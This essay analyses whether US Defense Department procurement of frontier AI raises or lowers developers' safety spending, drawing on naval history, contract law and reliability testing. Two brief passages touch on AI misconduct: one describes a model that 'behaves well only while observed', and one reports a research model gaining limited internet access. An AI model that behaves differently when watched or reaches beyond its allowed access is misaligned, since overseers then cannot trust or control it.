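# Does state-directed procurement raise or lower safety investment in frontier AI?

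## How governments buy weapons and frontier AI

In state-directed procurement, a government pays for a product and also decides what the maker builds, how it is tested or how fast it is delivered. Governments have bought warships, guns and aircraft this way for well over a century. Since 2025 the US Department of Defense has bought frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, from a handful of companies and attached conditions to the deals. It is an open question whether this makes the companies invest more or less in safety, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time that go into preventing harmful failure, misuse or loss of control.

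A state can refuse delivery until a product passes a test that no private customer would have the money or standing to impose, but it can also set a deadline that leaves no time for testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, wants the military to do due diligence and testing before it adopts new technology, and complains that concern about the dangers of military AI has lagged behind its use. The Defense Department's leadership has favored speed. The law professor Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, quotes a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend. The memo is weak evidence about company budgets, though, because a supplier in a hurry might still spend heavily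 on safety if it feared losing the contract over one embarrassing failure.

### Buyer, director, maker

A state can play three roles in a purchase, and Britain's Royal Navy played all of them between 1903 and 1906.

A government acting as a buyer only pays for the weapon. In December 1903, Britain bought two battleships that Armstrong and Vickers, its biggest private arms firms, had nearly finished for Chile. A naval architect working for Chile had already chosen the guns and armor, and the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy, took the ships largely unchanged and named them Swiftsure and Triumph. A government acting as a director pays and also sets the design and the pace. Armstrong began building the battlecruiser HMS Invincible in 1906 at its own yard on the Tyne, but to the Admiralty's design. A government acting as a maker runs the factory. The Admiralty owned and staffed the Royal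 Dockyard at Portsmouth, which built HMS Dreadnought, although a private firm, Parsons, supplied the turbines.

The state's role matters for safety because it determines who can order a test and who pays for it. A state that only buys a product gets whatever care the maker has already taken, and can change that only by choosing another product or threatening to. A state that directs development can add a safety margin to the design or remove one. A state that makes the product itself bears the whole cost, so no supplier's safety budget is involved.

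### From requirement to use

A purchase starts with a requirement, a contract term stating what the product must do or withstand. For a battleship, the Admiralty set requirements including speed, gun caliber and armor thickness. Its naval architects then designed the ship, private yards bid for the work, and the winner signed a contract with a price and a delivery date. During construction, Admiralty overseers checked materials and workmanship at the yard. A delivered item must then pass an acceptance test before the buyer takes it. For guns and shells, this test is called proof. Gunners proved a gun by firing it with a heavier charge than it would use in service. The finished ship ran speed trials and fired its guns at sea before the navy commissioned it. For as long as it served, the ship needed refits, new linings for worn gun barrels and fresh ammunition.

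The US Department of Defense buys its most complex weapons through a process descended from this sequence. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, describes a "major capability" pathway that runs through technology development, system development and production, with a formal review, called a milestone decision, between phases. Milestone C is the decision to begin production. Neenan notes in *Defense Primer* that some programs get procurement money before they have Milestone C approval, which makes it easier to start producing a system before its testing is finished, an overlap known as concurrency.

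There are also faster routes. One gives a program up to five years to produce a prototype that troops can use in the field. Another expects production to begin within six months, and a third delivers software in repeated small releases. The six-month route typically has fewer reviews and, according to GAO, suits relatively mature technology. It is debatable whether a frontier model counts as mature. Millions of people use such models daily, but nobody can predict with much confidence how one will behave in a new setting.

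Frontier AI also changes the order of the steps. A navy wrote its requirement and then waited two or three years for the ship, but an AI company has usually trained its model for the commercial market before any official writes a requirement. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the leading supplier changes every month, perhaps every week. An acceptance test of one version may therefore be out of date long before the contract ends.

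### The naval race in outline

The best-known case of states buying weapons to compete with each other is the Anglo-German naval race. The German Navy Law of 1898 provided for nineteen battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled that number. Because the law set the fleet's size and the age at which ships were replaced, German shipyards could anticipate orders years ahead. According to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*, a 1908 amendment cut a battleship's official life to 20 years, which made two older classes obsolete on paper and gave Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the navy office, six new battleships.

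HMS Dreadnought, which Britain completed in 1906, carried ten heavy guns of one caliber and was faster than any other battleship. It outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own, so Germany could compete on more even terms. Early in 1909 the Admiralty warned the British cabinet that Germany might be gathering materials and starting ships ahead of its published timetable. Ministers argued over whether to order four ships or six, crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government ordered eight. Germany did not speed up its shipbuilding as much as the Admiralty had feared.

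In Britain the Royal Dockyards usually built the first ship of a new class, and private yards, including Armstrong's and Vickers', built most of the rest. Both firms also made guns, gun mountings and armor. The Admiralty could thus compare a contractor's price and workmanship with those of its own yards. Germany had imperial dockyards at Wilhelmshaven and Kiel as well as private yards, but for heavy guns it depended almost entirely on Krupp of Essen, which also supplied much of the armor and owned a shipyard. The German navy therefore could not make the same comparison for its heavy guns. The US Department of Defense cannot make it for frontier models today, because it does not train any.

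Britain won its naval race with Germany. When war broke out, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 26, counting ships still under construction, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). History of War's count, which includes only finished ships, is 20 to 13.

### What the Department of Defense has bought

The department's frontier AI buying began in earnest with four agreements in 2025. OpenAI got the first, according to the trade outlet DefenseScoop, and Anthropic, Google and xAI followed. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced a ceiling of $200 million for each company, or $800 million in total, though the department may spend much less.

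The terms were not public until a lawsuit forced the release of more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". This is much looser than a battleship's specification because a tester could not fail a model against it, though the redacted passages may contain firmer requirements. All four agreements also provide for the company and the department to exchange data. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement lets the company's engineers work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. It also has a section on "System Oversight" that the government redacted completely. Biddle found no such section in the Google or xAI documents, but that may mean little because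 the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

The largest deployment by headcount is GenAI.mil, a portal that the department opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It had almost 1.7 million users as of July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's security grade for sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance applies to the computing environment that holds the data and is not an acceptance test of the model, which could still give dangerous advice.

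On May 1, 2026 the department announced agreements for classified work with eight companies: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle classified data up to top secret, "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish whether all eight were already authorized to run on those networks, and WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) noted that officials gave no contract values or dates. Outsiders therefore cannot total the department's spending on frontier AI. Anthropic was absent because it would not give up contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department blacklisted it for this refusal,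 and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Some models reach soldiers through an integrator, a contractor that builds other companies' products into a system of its own and sells the result. Anthropic's Claude, the first frontier model on the classified networks, got there through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System helps commanders find and choose targets. The CDAO also offered models through Advana, a department data platform, and through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage.

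Under such an arrangement, the developer has a private commercial agreement with the integrator, which holds the government contract. Tillipman points out that the developer's own deal with the department may then not fully govern how soldiers use the model. Anyone who writes a safety term into one contract has to check that it also applies under the other. The integrator can also replace the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that the Palantir work had switched to other models months earlier. Test results for Claude would be of little use in judging its replacements.

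Of the three roles, the department mostly fills that of buyer, and it is nowhere near being a maker. The CDAO describes its approach as "commercial-first", and GenAI.mil offers government versions of products that anyone can buy. The prototype agreements move the department some way toward the director's role, because under them company engineers adapt models to military tasks.

### Ordinary contracts and "other transactions"

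Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses for matters such as cost records, contract changes and disputes. The government can end such a contract for its own convenience. During a dispute, the contractor normally has to keep working and claim money afterwards under the Contract Disputes Act.

An "other transaction" agreement is not bound by that rulebook. GAO says the parties start from a blank sheet of paper and negotiate whatever terms the officials think the project needs. In 1989 Congress gave the power to make these agreements to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the department's agency for breakthrough technology, and later extended it to the whole department. These agreements appeal to companies that have never sold to the government and do not want to set up a special accounting system to do so. Tillipman identifies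 Anthropic's 2025 award as a two-year prototype agreement of this kind.

GAO reports that the department committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Hegseth made them the default for software programs. JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5* describes a November 2025 memo signaling a coming order to use them, or other routes outside the rulebook, wherever feasible. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) cautions that the law still limits them to research or prototype projects. That limit is loose, because *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the department's acquisition school, DAU, counts a pilot or a novel military application of commercial technology as a prototype.

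Approval rules apply to each agreement separately. A prototype agreement worth more than $500 million requires an under secretary's written determination and 30 days' notice to Congress. Four agreements of up to $200 million each do not trigger these requirements, although together they exceed $500 million.

For safety, the main difference between an ordinary contract and an other transaction is in the default terms. If an official forgets a clause in an ordinary contract, the regulation may already supply it, but an other transaction includes a safety test, a right to inspect or a procedure for disputes only if someone negotiated it. This freedom could improve safety, since no standard clause fits a frontier model and a careful official can write a better one, but it makes the terms depend entirely on that official's care and bargaining power. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 offers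 a partial remedy. It would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Weapons officials seem wary of using agreements written from scratch once production begins in earnest. Of 18 weapon programs that GAO examined, ten planned to switch to a standard contract at that point, partly to see the contractor's costs. The closest precedent for military use of a commercial AI model is probably an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft adapted for the Army under a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion. Hardware and software faults delayed the headset, and the Army later shrank the program.

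A company can move from prototype to production without competing again if the department held a competition for the prototype, the original agreement allowed for a follow-on production deal, and the company "successfully completed" the prototype. According to DAU, an official must certify that the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the success metrics in the agreement, or produced a particularly favorable result. Any one of these is enough. A model could therefore fail a demanding safety test in the success metrics and still go into production because it met the technical goals. To prevent this, the agreement has to make the safety test one of the key technical goals and bar officials from certifying completion on the other grounds until the model passes.

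## Deciding whether a purchase adds to safety spending

A developer can pass a contract's safety test without spending more on safety. It may have already run the same test for commercial customers, or it may staff the new test by taking engineers off other safety work. To judge whether a purchase adds to safety spending, an official needs to know what safety work the money paid for and what the company would have done without the sale, but contracts rarely include this information.

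### Three kinds of safety investment

Some safety investment goes into reliability, the probability that a system does what it should for a stated time under stated conditions. For a model that summarizes intelligence reports, higher reliability means fewer invented facts and fewer missed ones. The buyer notices the improvement in daily use and has good reason to pay for it.

Other investment protects against accident and misuse by paying for filters, monitoring, refusals of dangerous requests and security against model theft. Much of the benefit goes to people who are not party to the contract.

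The rest goes into research on alignment and on oversight, meaning ways to notice when a model isn't behaving as people intend. This research may bring benefits only several model generations later, and rivals can read whatever the company publishes.

Customers' self-interest favors reliability over the other two. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) treat procurement as one of four market mechanisms that can reward safer AI, alongside insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence. They value a risky AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the variability of that return, and λ is the customer's dislike of risk. A cautious customer will pay more for a predictable model. But the expected return is the customer's own, so the formula leaves out harm to everyone else unless someone adds it. A defense ministry could add it, since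 it is supposed to care about harm to the public, but I would not expect an official facing a delivery deadline to do so unprompted.

A single contract can raise one kind of safety investment and lower another. Suppose the Department of Defense pays a developer to reduce a model's errors in reading radar reports and to stop it refusing questions about weapons. The model becomes more reliable at the task but less protected against misuse. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Engineers who adapt a model to a military task could therefore do this by accident. If those engineers come from the alignment team, alignment research also loses staff, while the company's total safety budget stays the same or grows.

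### What the developer would have done anyway

Additional safety spending is what the developer spends on safety with the purchase minus what it would have spent without it. Nobody can observe the second amount, so an official has to estimate it from a baseline of what developers spend and do when no state buyer is involved.

Published figures are little help in setting a baseline, because none of the main developers seems to publish an audited safety budget or the share of its staff who work on safety. The best-known public figure is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling future superhuman systems. A year later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team doing this research had never come close to getting that much. An official who used the pledge as a baseline would have greatly overestimated existing safety spending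 and missed real gains from a contract.

Legal commitments are firmer, but it is hard to put a dollar figure on them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. These arrangements do not depend on a defense contract, but they also do not set a safety budget.

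The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will not slow its frontier development unilaterally. If he is right, a contract that paid for embedded evaluators would fund something Anthropic already intends to do, whereas one that paid for a longer test period before release might add to safety spending. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, so the filing may understate what it would spend on safety without a contract.

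How companies act under pressure is probably better evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. There is no sign that a defense customer asked for either pause. OpenAI already had a defense contract, but it was small enough that the case probably comes close to showing how a developer without a state buyer would act. Such delays are expensive and might not appear in a safety budget. Before crediting a contract with a similar pause, an official would first have to explain why OpenAI paused twice, apparently without a defense customer's request.

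Comparing suppliers with non-suppliers would not isolate a purchase's effect on safety spending. Anthropic no longer sells to the department and its rivals do, but Anthropic lost the business because it insisted on its safeguards. A gap between its safety spending and a rival's would therefore partly reflect the attitude that caused the split. Asking each bidder to declare its planned safety budget before the award avoids that problem, but a bidder gains by declaring a low figure and then presenting spending it had already planned as an addition.

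### How much the state matters as a customer

Anthropic's two-year agreement of 2025 had a $200 million ceiling, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. In July 2025 Anthropic's run rate, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, was $4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, so the contract could have supplied 2.5 percent of its income. By October 31, 2026, the run rate was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and the same $100 million would have been about 0.12 percent. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, which works out to the contract's full $200 million about every 26 hours.

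The share of revenue looks similarly small for the remaining suppliers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualized revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, so $100 million is at most half a percent of that. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, of which $100 million is about 0.025 percent. The classified agreements of May 2026 may be worth more.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that a developer can lose this customer with little effect on its revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $9 billion in January and grew about ninefold by the end of October.

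Naval arms firms before 1914 were in a very different position, because only a government would buy a battleship's guns. Armstrong and Vickers also built merchant ships and sold warships to Japan, Chile, Brazil and Turkey, so the Admiralty's share of their orders varied from year to year. But for a firm without foreign customers, the Admiralty could be nearly the whole market. Three British shipbuilders set up the Coventry Ordnance Works in 1905 to compete with Armstrong and Vickers in heavy guns and mountings, but it struggled to win large naval orders. Its managing director, H. H. Mulliner, had been pressing ministers with warnings about Krupp's expansion, and he came to believe that the Admiralty was punishing the firm for it. In 1909 the owners replaced him with Reginald Bacon, until then the Admiralty's director of naval ordnance, and big orders followed. Whether or not Mulliner was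 right about the motive, the owners evidently thought the Admiralty's goodwill was important enough to justify replacing him.

The Department of Defense can't starve a frontier developer like that, but it can hurt one by other means. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) lists the dispute with the department among the risks the company disclosed to investors. The threat also reaches companies that were never in a dispute. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that every other frontier developer watched a contract disagreement turn into a government-wide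 order to stop using Anthropic's technology.

The state can therefore raise or lower safety investment by much more than its payments alone would. A government that blacklisted companies for skipping tests would raise safety investment across the industry while spending almost nothing. In the one prominent case so far, the government blacklisted a company for keeping limits on how its AI could be used, which gives other companies a reason to spend less on such limits.

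### Whether public money draws in private money

Economists have studied for decades the related question of whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research and development (R&D) when a government pays for it. Public money could reduce private spending if a company bills the state for work it had already planned, or if the extra demand only raises scientists' pay. It could increase private spending if the state pays for a laboratory that then makes other projects cheaper.

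Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, compared private R&D with government-funded R&D from earlier years, using data on industries across the rich countries of the OECD and on individual firms in France. Because governments may favor industries that are already growing, they used only the part of the change in government funding that they could predict from defense R&D, which rises and falls largely for military reasons. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded R&D raised private R&D by roughly 5 percent, and that companies employed more researchers instead of just paying the same ones more.

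That percentage doesn't carry over to frontier AI because it comes from industries where the state pays for a substantial part of the research. A developer might spend $10 billion a year of its own money on research and hold a $100 million defense contract. If the contract grew by 10 percent, or $10 million, the estimate would imply another $500 million of private research, which is implausible. A company like Anthropic also has little shortage of cash for public money to relieve. By Mowshowitz's reading, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Experienced safety researchers are scarcer than cash, so displacing them from other work seems the bigger worry.

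*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question of how to write the contract. It studies US Air Force research awards to small businesses. In conventional competitions, the Air Force named the product it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, where firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the resulting rank decided who won. The study compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which are probably similar apart from the award. This design, called regression discontinuity, addresses the kind of selection problem that biases a comparison between Anthropic and its rivals. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

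Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later defense contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, venture capital by 12 points and a patent by 8.9 points. The gain in venture capital was 178 percent of the sample average. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of the three, but they raised the chance of winning another award from the same program, which Howell and colleagues regard as a sign of lock-in.

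An open award seems to work partly as a signal, because a start-up can show investors that a large military customer wants its product. Anduril, now a major maker of military drones and software, was an early winner. A frontier developer with more than a billion dollars of revenue a week doesn't need an award to attract investors. None of the study's outcomes measured safety, either. Extra private research might go entirely into making the product more capable, in which case safety's share of the budget would fall even as the measured outcomes improved.

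Still, the result is a problem for anyone who drafts safety terms, because buyers usually respond to a supplier who cuts corners by tightening the specification. A possible compromise is for the buyer to specify which failures it will not accept and let the developer choose how to prevent them. Howell and colleagues offer some indirect support for this, since they found that among the conventional competitions, awards on more loosely worded topics did increase patenting.

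### Quality that a contract cannot specify

The classic theory of why suppliers cut corners comes from Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). They asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor, using prisons as their main example. They argue that because no contract can list everything the government wants, a supplier can save money in ways that lower quality without breaking any term.

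In their model the supplier chooses how much effort to put into cutting costs (*e*) and improving quality (*i*). The benefit to society is B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i), where b(e) is the quality lost through cost cutting and β(i) is the gain from improvements, net of what they cost to provide. The supplier's cost is C = C₀ − c(e). Society does best when the last unit of cost-cutting effort saves just enough to cover both the effort and the lost quality, so that c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where the prime marks the effect of one more unit of effort. But a private supplier keeps the whole saving and bears none of the lost quality, so it cuts costs until c′(e) = 1, which takes more effort than is best for society.

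By contrast, the supplier invests too little in improvements. It gets paid for one only if the government agrees to a higher price, and in the model the two sides split the gain equally. The supplier therefore stops investing when ½β′(i) = 1, although society would want it to continue until β′(i) = 1. A government employee has even weaker incentives, both to cut costs and to improve quality. Contracting out is therefore cheaper, but quality may be higher or lower.

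Hart and colleagues illustrate the danger with a detention center in New Jersey that ESMOR, a private company, ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract by bidding well below a competitor, partly because it assumed lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but its terms still allowed ESMOR to employ people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Better drafting would have dealt with only part of this, because ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements and the immigration service did little about it.

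Hart and colleagues were optimistic about weapons because they thought that "well-specified performance requirements" could largely prevent the loss of quality and that private firms had stronger reasons to innovate. Such requirements could plausibly work for a battleship's speed or a gun's strength. For a frontier model, they work best for reliability, where a buyer can count errors on a fixed set of tasks. Requirements for preventing misuse are harder to specify, since an attacker may try something the test left out. Alignment research has no delivered item to test. The theory therefore predicts that a contract that pays for measured reliability will draw effort away from work it doesn't measure.

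The model assumes that the supplier has no other customer for the service, but a frontier developer has millions. A reputation for dangerous products could cost it far more than it would save by skimping on safety. Hart and colleagues agree that competition for customers usually protects quality, and they think it would work well for schools. They are less hopeful about hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. I think alignment is closer to the hospital case. Customers will quickly notice an AI model that gets sums wrong, but not one that behaves well only while observed.

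Their model also leaves out cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses whatever the supplier spends and adds a fee. A supplier paid this way gains nothing by skimping on safety, but it has little reason to save money elsewhere. The government must also be able to see the supplier's costs. "Other transaction" agreements spare companies the special accounting system, which makes it hard to find out whether safety spending rose.

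### A worked example

A hypothetical developer earns $100 million a year from a defense contract and spends $10 million of it on safety. Without the contract, its safety budget would be $500 million a year. Each row of the table shows one possible effect on its own.

| Assumed effect of the contract | Change in yearly safety spending | Change relative to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| The developer spends a tenth of the contract income on safety | +$10 million | +2% |
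| The same, but it would have spent $4 million of this anyway | +$6 million | +1.2% |
| It extends a monitoring system built for the contract to all its customers, for $40 million a year | +$40 million | +8% |
| A delivery deadline makes it cut a fifth of its $150 million of testing before release | −$30 million | −6% |

The direct gain is 2 percent at best, and a 2 percent cut in the developer's own safety budget would cancel it. Doubling the safety share of the contract to a fifth would bring the gain to only 4 percent. An official would do better to find out whether the contract changes the products that everyone else buys, or when the developer releases them.

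Federal buying has changed a whole market before. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. According to Tillipman, vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, and other large buyers began asking for the same accessibility documentation.

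For release dates, the closest thing to a test is a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before other trusted partners get them. OpenAI agreed within days. The government's access period delays release only if the company adds it to its own testing period. If the two run at the same time, the government gets early access and the model comes out on the same day as it would have otherwise.

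The accessibility precedent also depends on suppliers selling everyone the same product. A developer that already maintains a separate government version, as those on GenAI.mil do, can add a new safeguard to that version only. In the example, that would keep the gain at 2 percent or less.

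## Writing a safety requirement that can be tested

Hart and colleagues expected well-specified requirements to protect quality in weapons buying, and the US Navy's armor purchases from 1887 on support that prediction fairly well. The Navy wanted American armor for the steel ships replacing its old fleet, but no American company could make thick armor plate. Navy Secretary William Whitney combined the orders for armor and heavy gun forgings so that a steelmaker would find it worth building a plant.

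The Bethlehem Iron Company of Pennsylvania signed the armor contract on June 1, 1887. The contract covered about 6,700 tons at an average of about $536 a ton, according to *Armor Plate for the Navy*, a pamphlet from the late 1890s that takes the armor makers' side. The Navy asked for plain steel, cooled in oil and then reheated to make it less brittle. Before accepting a batch of plates, officers picked a sample and fired shells at it. If the sample failed, the Navy could reject the batch.

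The Navy also used firing trials to decide what to ask for next. At Annapolis in September 1890, gunners fired at three plates, one of ordinary steel, one of nickel steel and one of steel-faced iron. The steel-faced iron broke up and the ordinary steel cracked, but the nickel steel held. The Navy then specified nickel steel, and later the Harvey process, which hardens the face of a plate by adding carbon, and it paid extra for both.

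By the late 1890s, according to the pamphlet, a plate one-third thinner and lighter gave the same protection at the same price per ton. The makers stood to gain from that claim, but Bethlehem had won an order from Russia against European competitors, which suggests the quality was real. The test worked only if the sample was representative, and Carnegie's mill cheated on its samples in the 1890s.

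The Navy did worse when it told Bethlehem how to make the armor. At the Navy's suggestion, the company installed a 125-ton hammer, the largest in the world, and replaced it within three years with a 14,000-ton forging press. The firing test applied only to the finished plate, so Bethlehem could change machines and still meet the requirement.

A testable standard also works only if a company is willing to sell under it. Carnegie's company at first refused to make armor because it saw little profit in it, and agreed in 1890 only after the president and the Navy secretary urged it to. In March 1897, Congress capped the price at $300 a ton, and both Bethlehem and Carnegie declined to bid, even though each had built a plant costing more than $3 million and had few other buyers for armor. A frontier developer could much more easily turn down a contract that required an expensive test, because the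 Department of Defense supplies so little of its revenue.

### Putting a number on reliability

Firing a shell at a plate shows whether it can penetrate, but a radio that works today may fail next week. By the early 1950s, according to one much-repeated estimate, the US military was spending about two dollars a year to maintain each dollar's worth of its electronics. In 1952 the Department of Defense set up the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE), with members from the services and industry. Its 1957 report recommended that buyers set a minimum reliability figure for each type of equipment and that manufacturers test both prototypes and production samples to prove they met it.

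The department turned these ideas into a standard, MIL-STD-781, in 1963. Under its test plans, testers ran equipment through cycles of heat, cold and vibration and counted the failures. Each plan started from two average times between failures, the shortest the buyer would tolerate and the longer one the maker was aiming for.

Suppose the Army will not tolerate a radio that fails more often than once every 100 hours, and the maker aims for 300. Under one of the shorter plans in a later edition, the radios run for 430 hours in total, and the design passes if they fail no more than twice. A radio that fails every 100 hours has about a 20 percent chance of passing by luck, while a 300-hour radio has about an 82 percent chance of passing. Telling a 100-hour radio from a 150-hour one, with a 10 to 12 percent risk of error in each direction, takes about 4,500 hours of testing.

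This arithmetic gives the maker a reason to spend money on reliability. A radio that only just meets the minimum will usually fail the test, so a maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build one about three times better. The buyer doesn't need to know how much the maker spends.

The Minuteman nuclear missile program shows how demanding a buyer's testable requirements could be. The missile sat in its silo for years with its guidance system running, so its transistors and resistors had to last far longer than ordinary military parts. Autonetics, the guidance contractor, set a target failure rate for each type of part. The strictest target was around 0.001 percent per 1,000 hours, or one failure in 100 million hours of operation, which required roughly a hundredfold improvement.

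Autonetics could hardly prove such a rate by testing parts under normal conditions. To show it with 95 percent confidence, a supplier would have to run 10,000 parts for almost three and a half years without a failure. Engineers instead ran parts at higher temperatures and voltages to make them fail sooner, then estimated the rate under normal conditions. They cut open the failed parts to find the cause, made the supplier correct the production process, and allowed no further changes to it without approval.

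Autonetics reported large improvements for many types of part, though some improved more than others. In *Making Silicon Valley* (2006), the historian of technology Christophe Lécuyer describes how the Minuteman program led one supplier, Fairchild Semiconductor, to tighten its controls and move toward the planar process, which seals a transistor under a layer of oxide and later became the basis of commercial microchips. The whole market benefited, as it did with accessible software. But the Fairchild physicist Jean Hoerni had sketched the planar idea in 1957, before the Minuteman work, so the program probably did more to speed up the process's development than to cause it.

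Even with good parts, the guidance system of the next version, Minuteman II, failed much more often than planned in its first years of service. A contract that sets targets for components still needs a test of the whole system.

### What happened after 1994

By the 1990s, military standards had a reputation for making the Defense Department pay for separate production lines when commercial electronics were often just as good. In June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to describe the performance they wanted and to use military specifications only with a waiver. The department reduced MIL-STD-781 to a non-binding handbook. In 1998 it canceled MIL-STD-785, which had required contractors to run a reliability program during development.

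The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, reported in 2008 that the share of Army systems meeting their reliability requirements in operational tests fell from 41 percent between 1985 and 1990 to 20 percent between 1996 and 2000. In *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Academies panel found that a high percentage of defense systems were still falling short.

The timing makes it hard to blame Perry's reform for the missed requirements. A major weapon often takes close to a decade to go from development contract to operational test, so many of the systems tested between 1996 and 2000 must have begun under the old standards, although officials could amend contracts along the way. Most systems had also missed their requirements in the late 1980s, when every standard was in force.

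The department was changing in other ways too. The Defense Science Board blamed much of the decline on the loss of experienced engineers and managers, in government and industry, and on weak programs for finding and fixing faults during development. These causes are hard to separate, since an office that has lost its reliability engineers can't enforce a reliability standard even if the contract contains one. Dropping the standards probably did some harm, especially where they had made contractors start reliability work early, but a fall from 41 to 20 percent is too large to attribute to that alone.

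Some of the old guidance was worth dropping. The National Academies panel was very critical of MIL-HDBK-217, a handbook that engineers used to predict a system's reliability by adding up the failure rates listed in tables for its parts. The handbook's predictions were often far from what happened in the field. An AI contract could have the same problem if it accepted a developer's benchmark scores as a prediction of how the system would behave in military use.

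### How many trials a requirement needs

For an AI model the buyer can count tasks instead of hours. Suppose a contract requires that a model make a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 tasks, and the buyer wants 95 percent confidence. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n tasks in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The buyer wants this chance to be no more than 5 percent when p is 1 in 1,000:

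(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show that it makes a dangerous error no more than once in 1,000 tasks, the model has to complete about 3,000 tasks without one. For a limit of once in 10,000, it has to complete about 30,000. These figures come from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the allowed error rate.

A test that allows no errors can fail good models. A model that errs once in 10,000 tasks, ten times better than the first requirement, would still fail the 3,000-task test about a quarter of the time. Allowing one error would fail fewer good models, but the buyer would then need about 4,740 tasks for the same confidence.

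The work needed for 30,000 trials depends on how the answers are graded. If a computer can check them, a developer can run the trials quickly. If a specialist needs ten minutes for each one, grading takes 5,000 hours. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 is a modest standard at military scale. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users gave a model one task a day, that rate would mean 170 errors a day.

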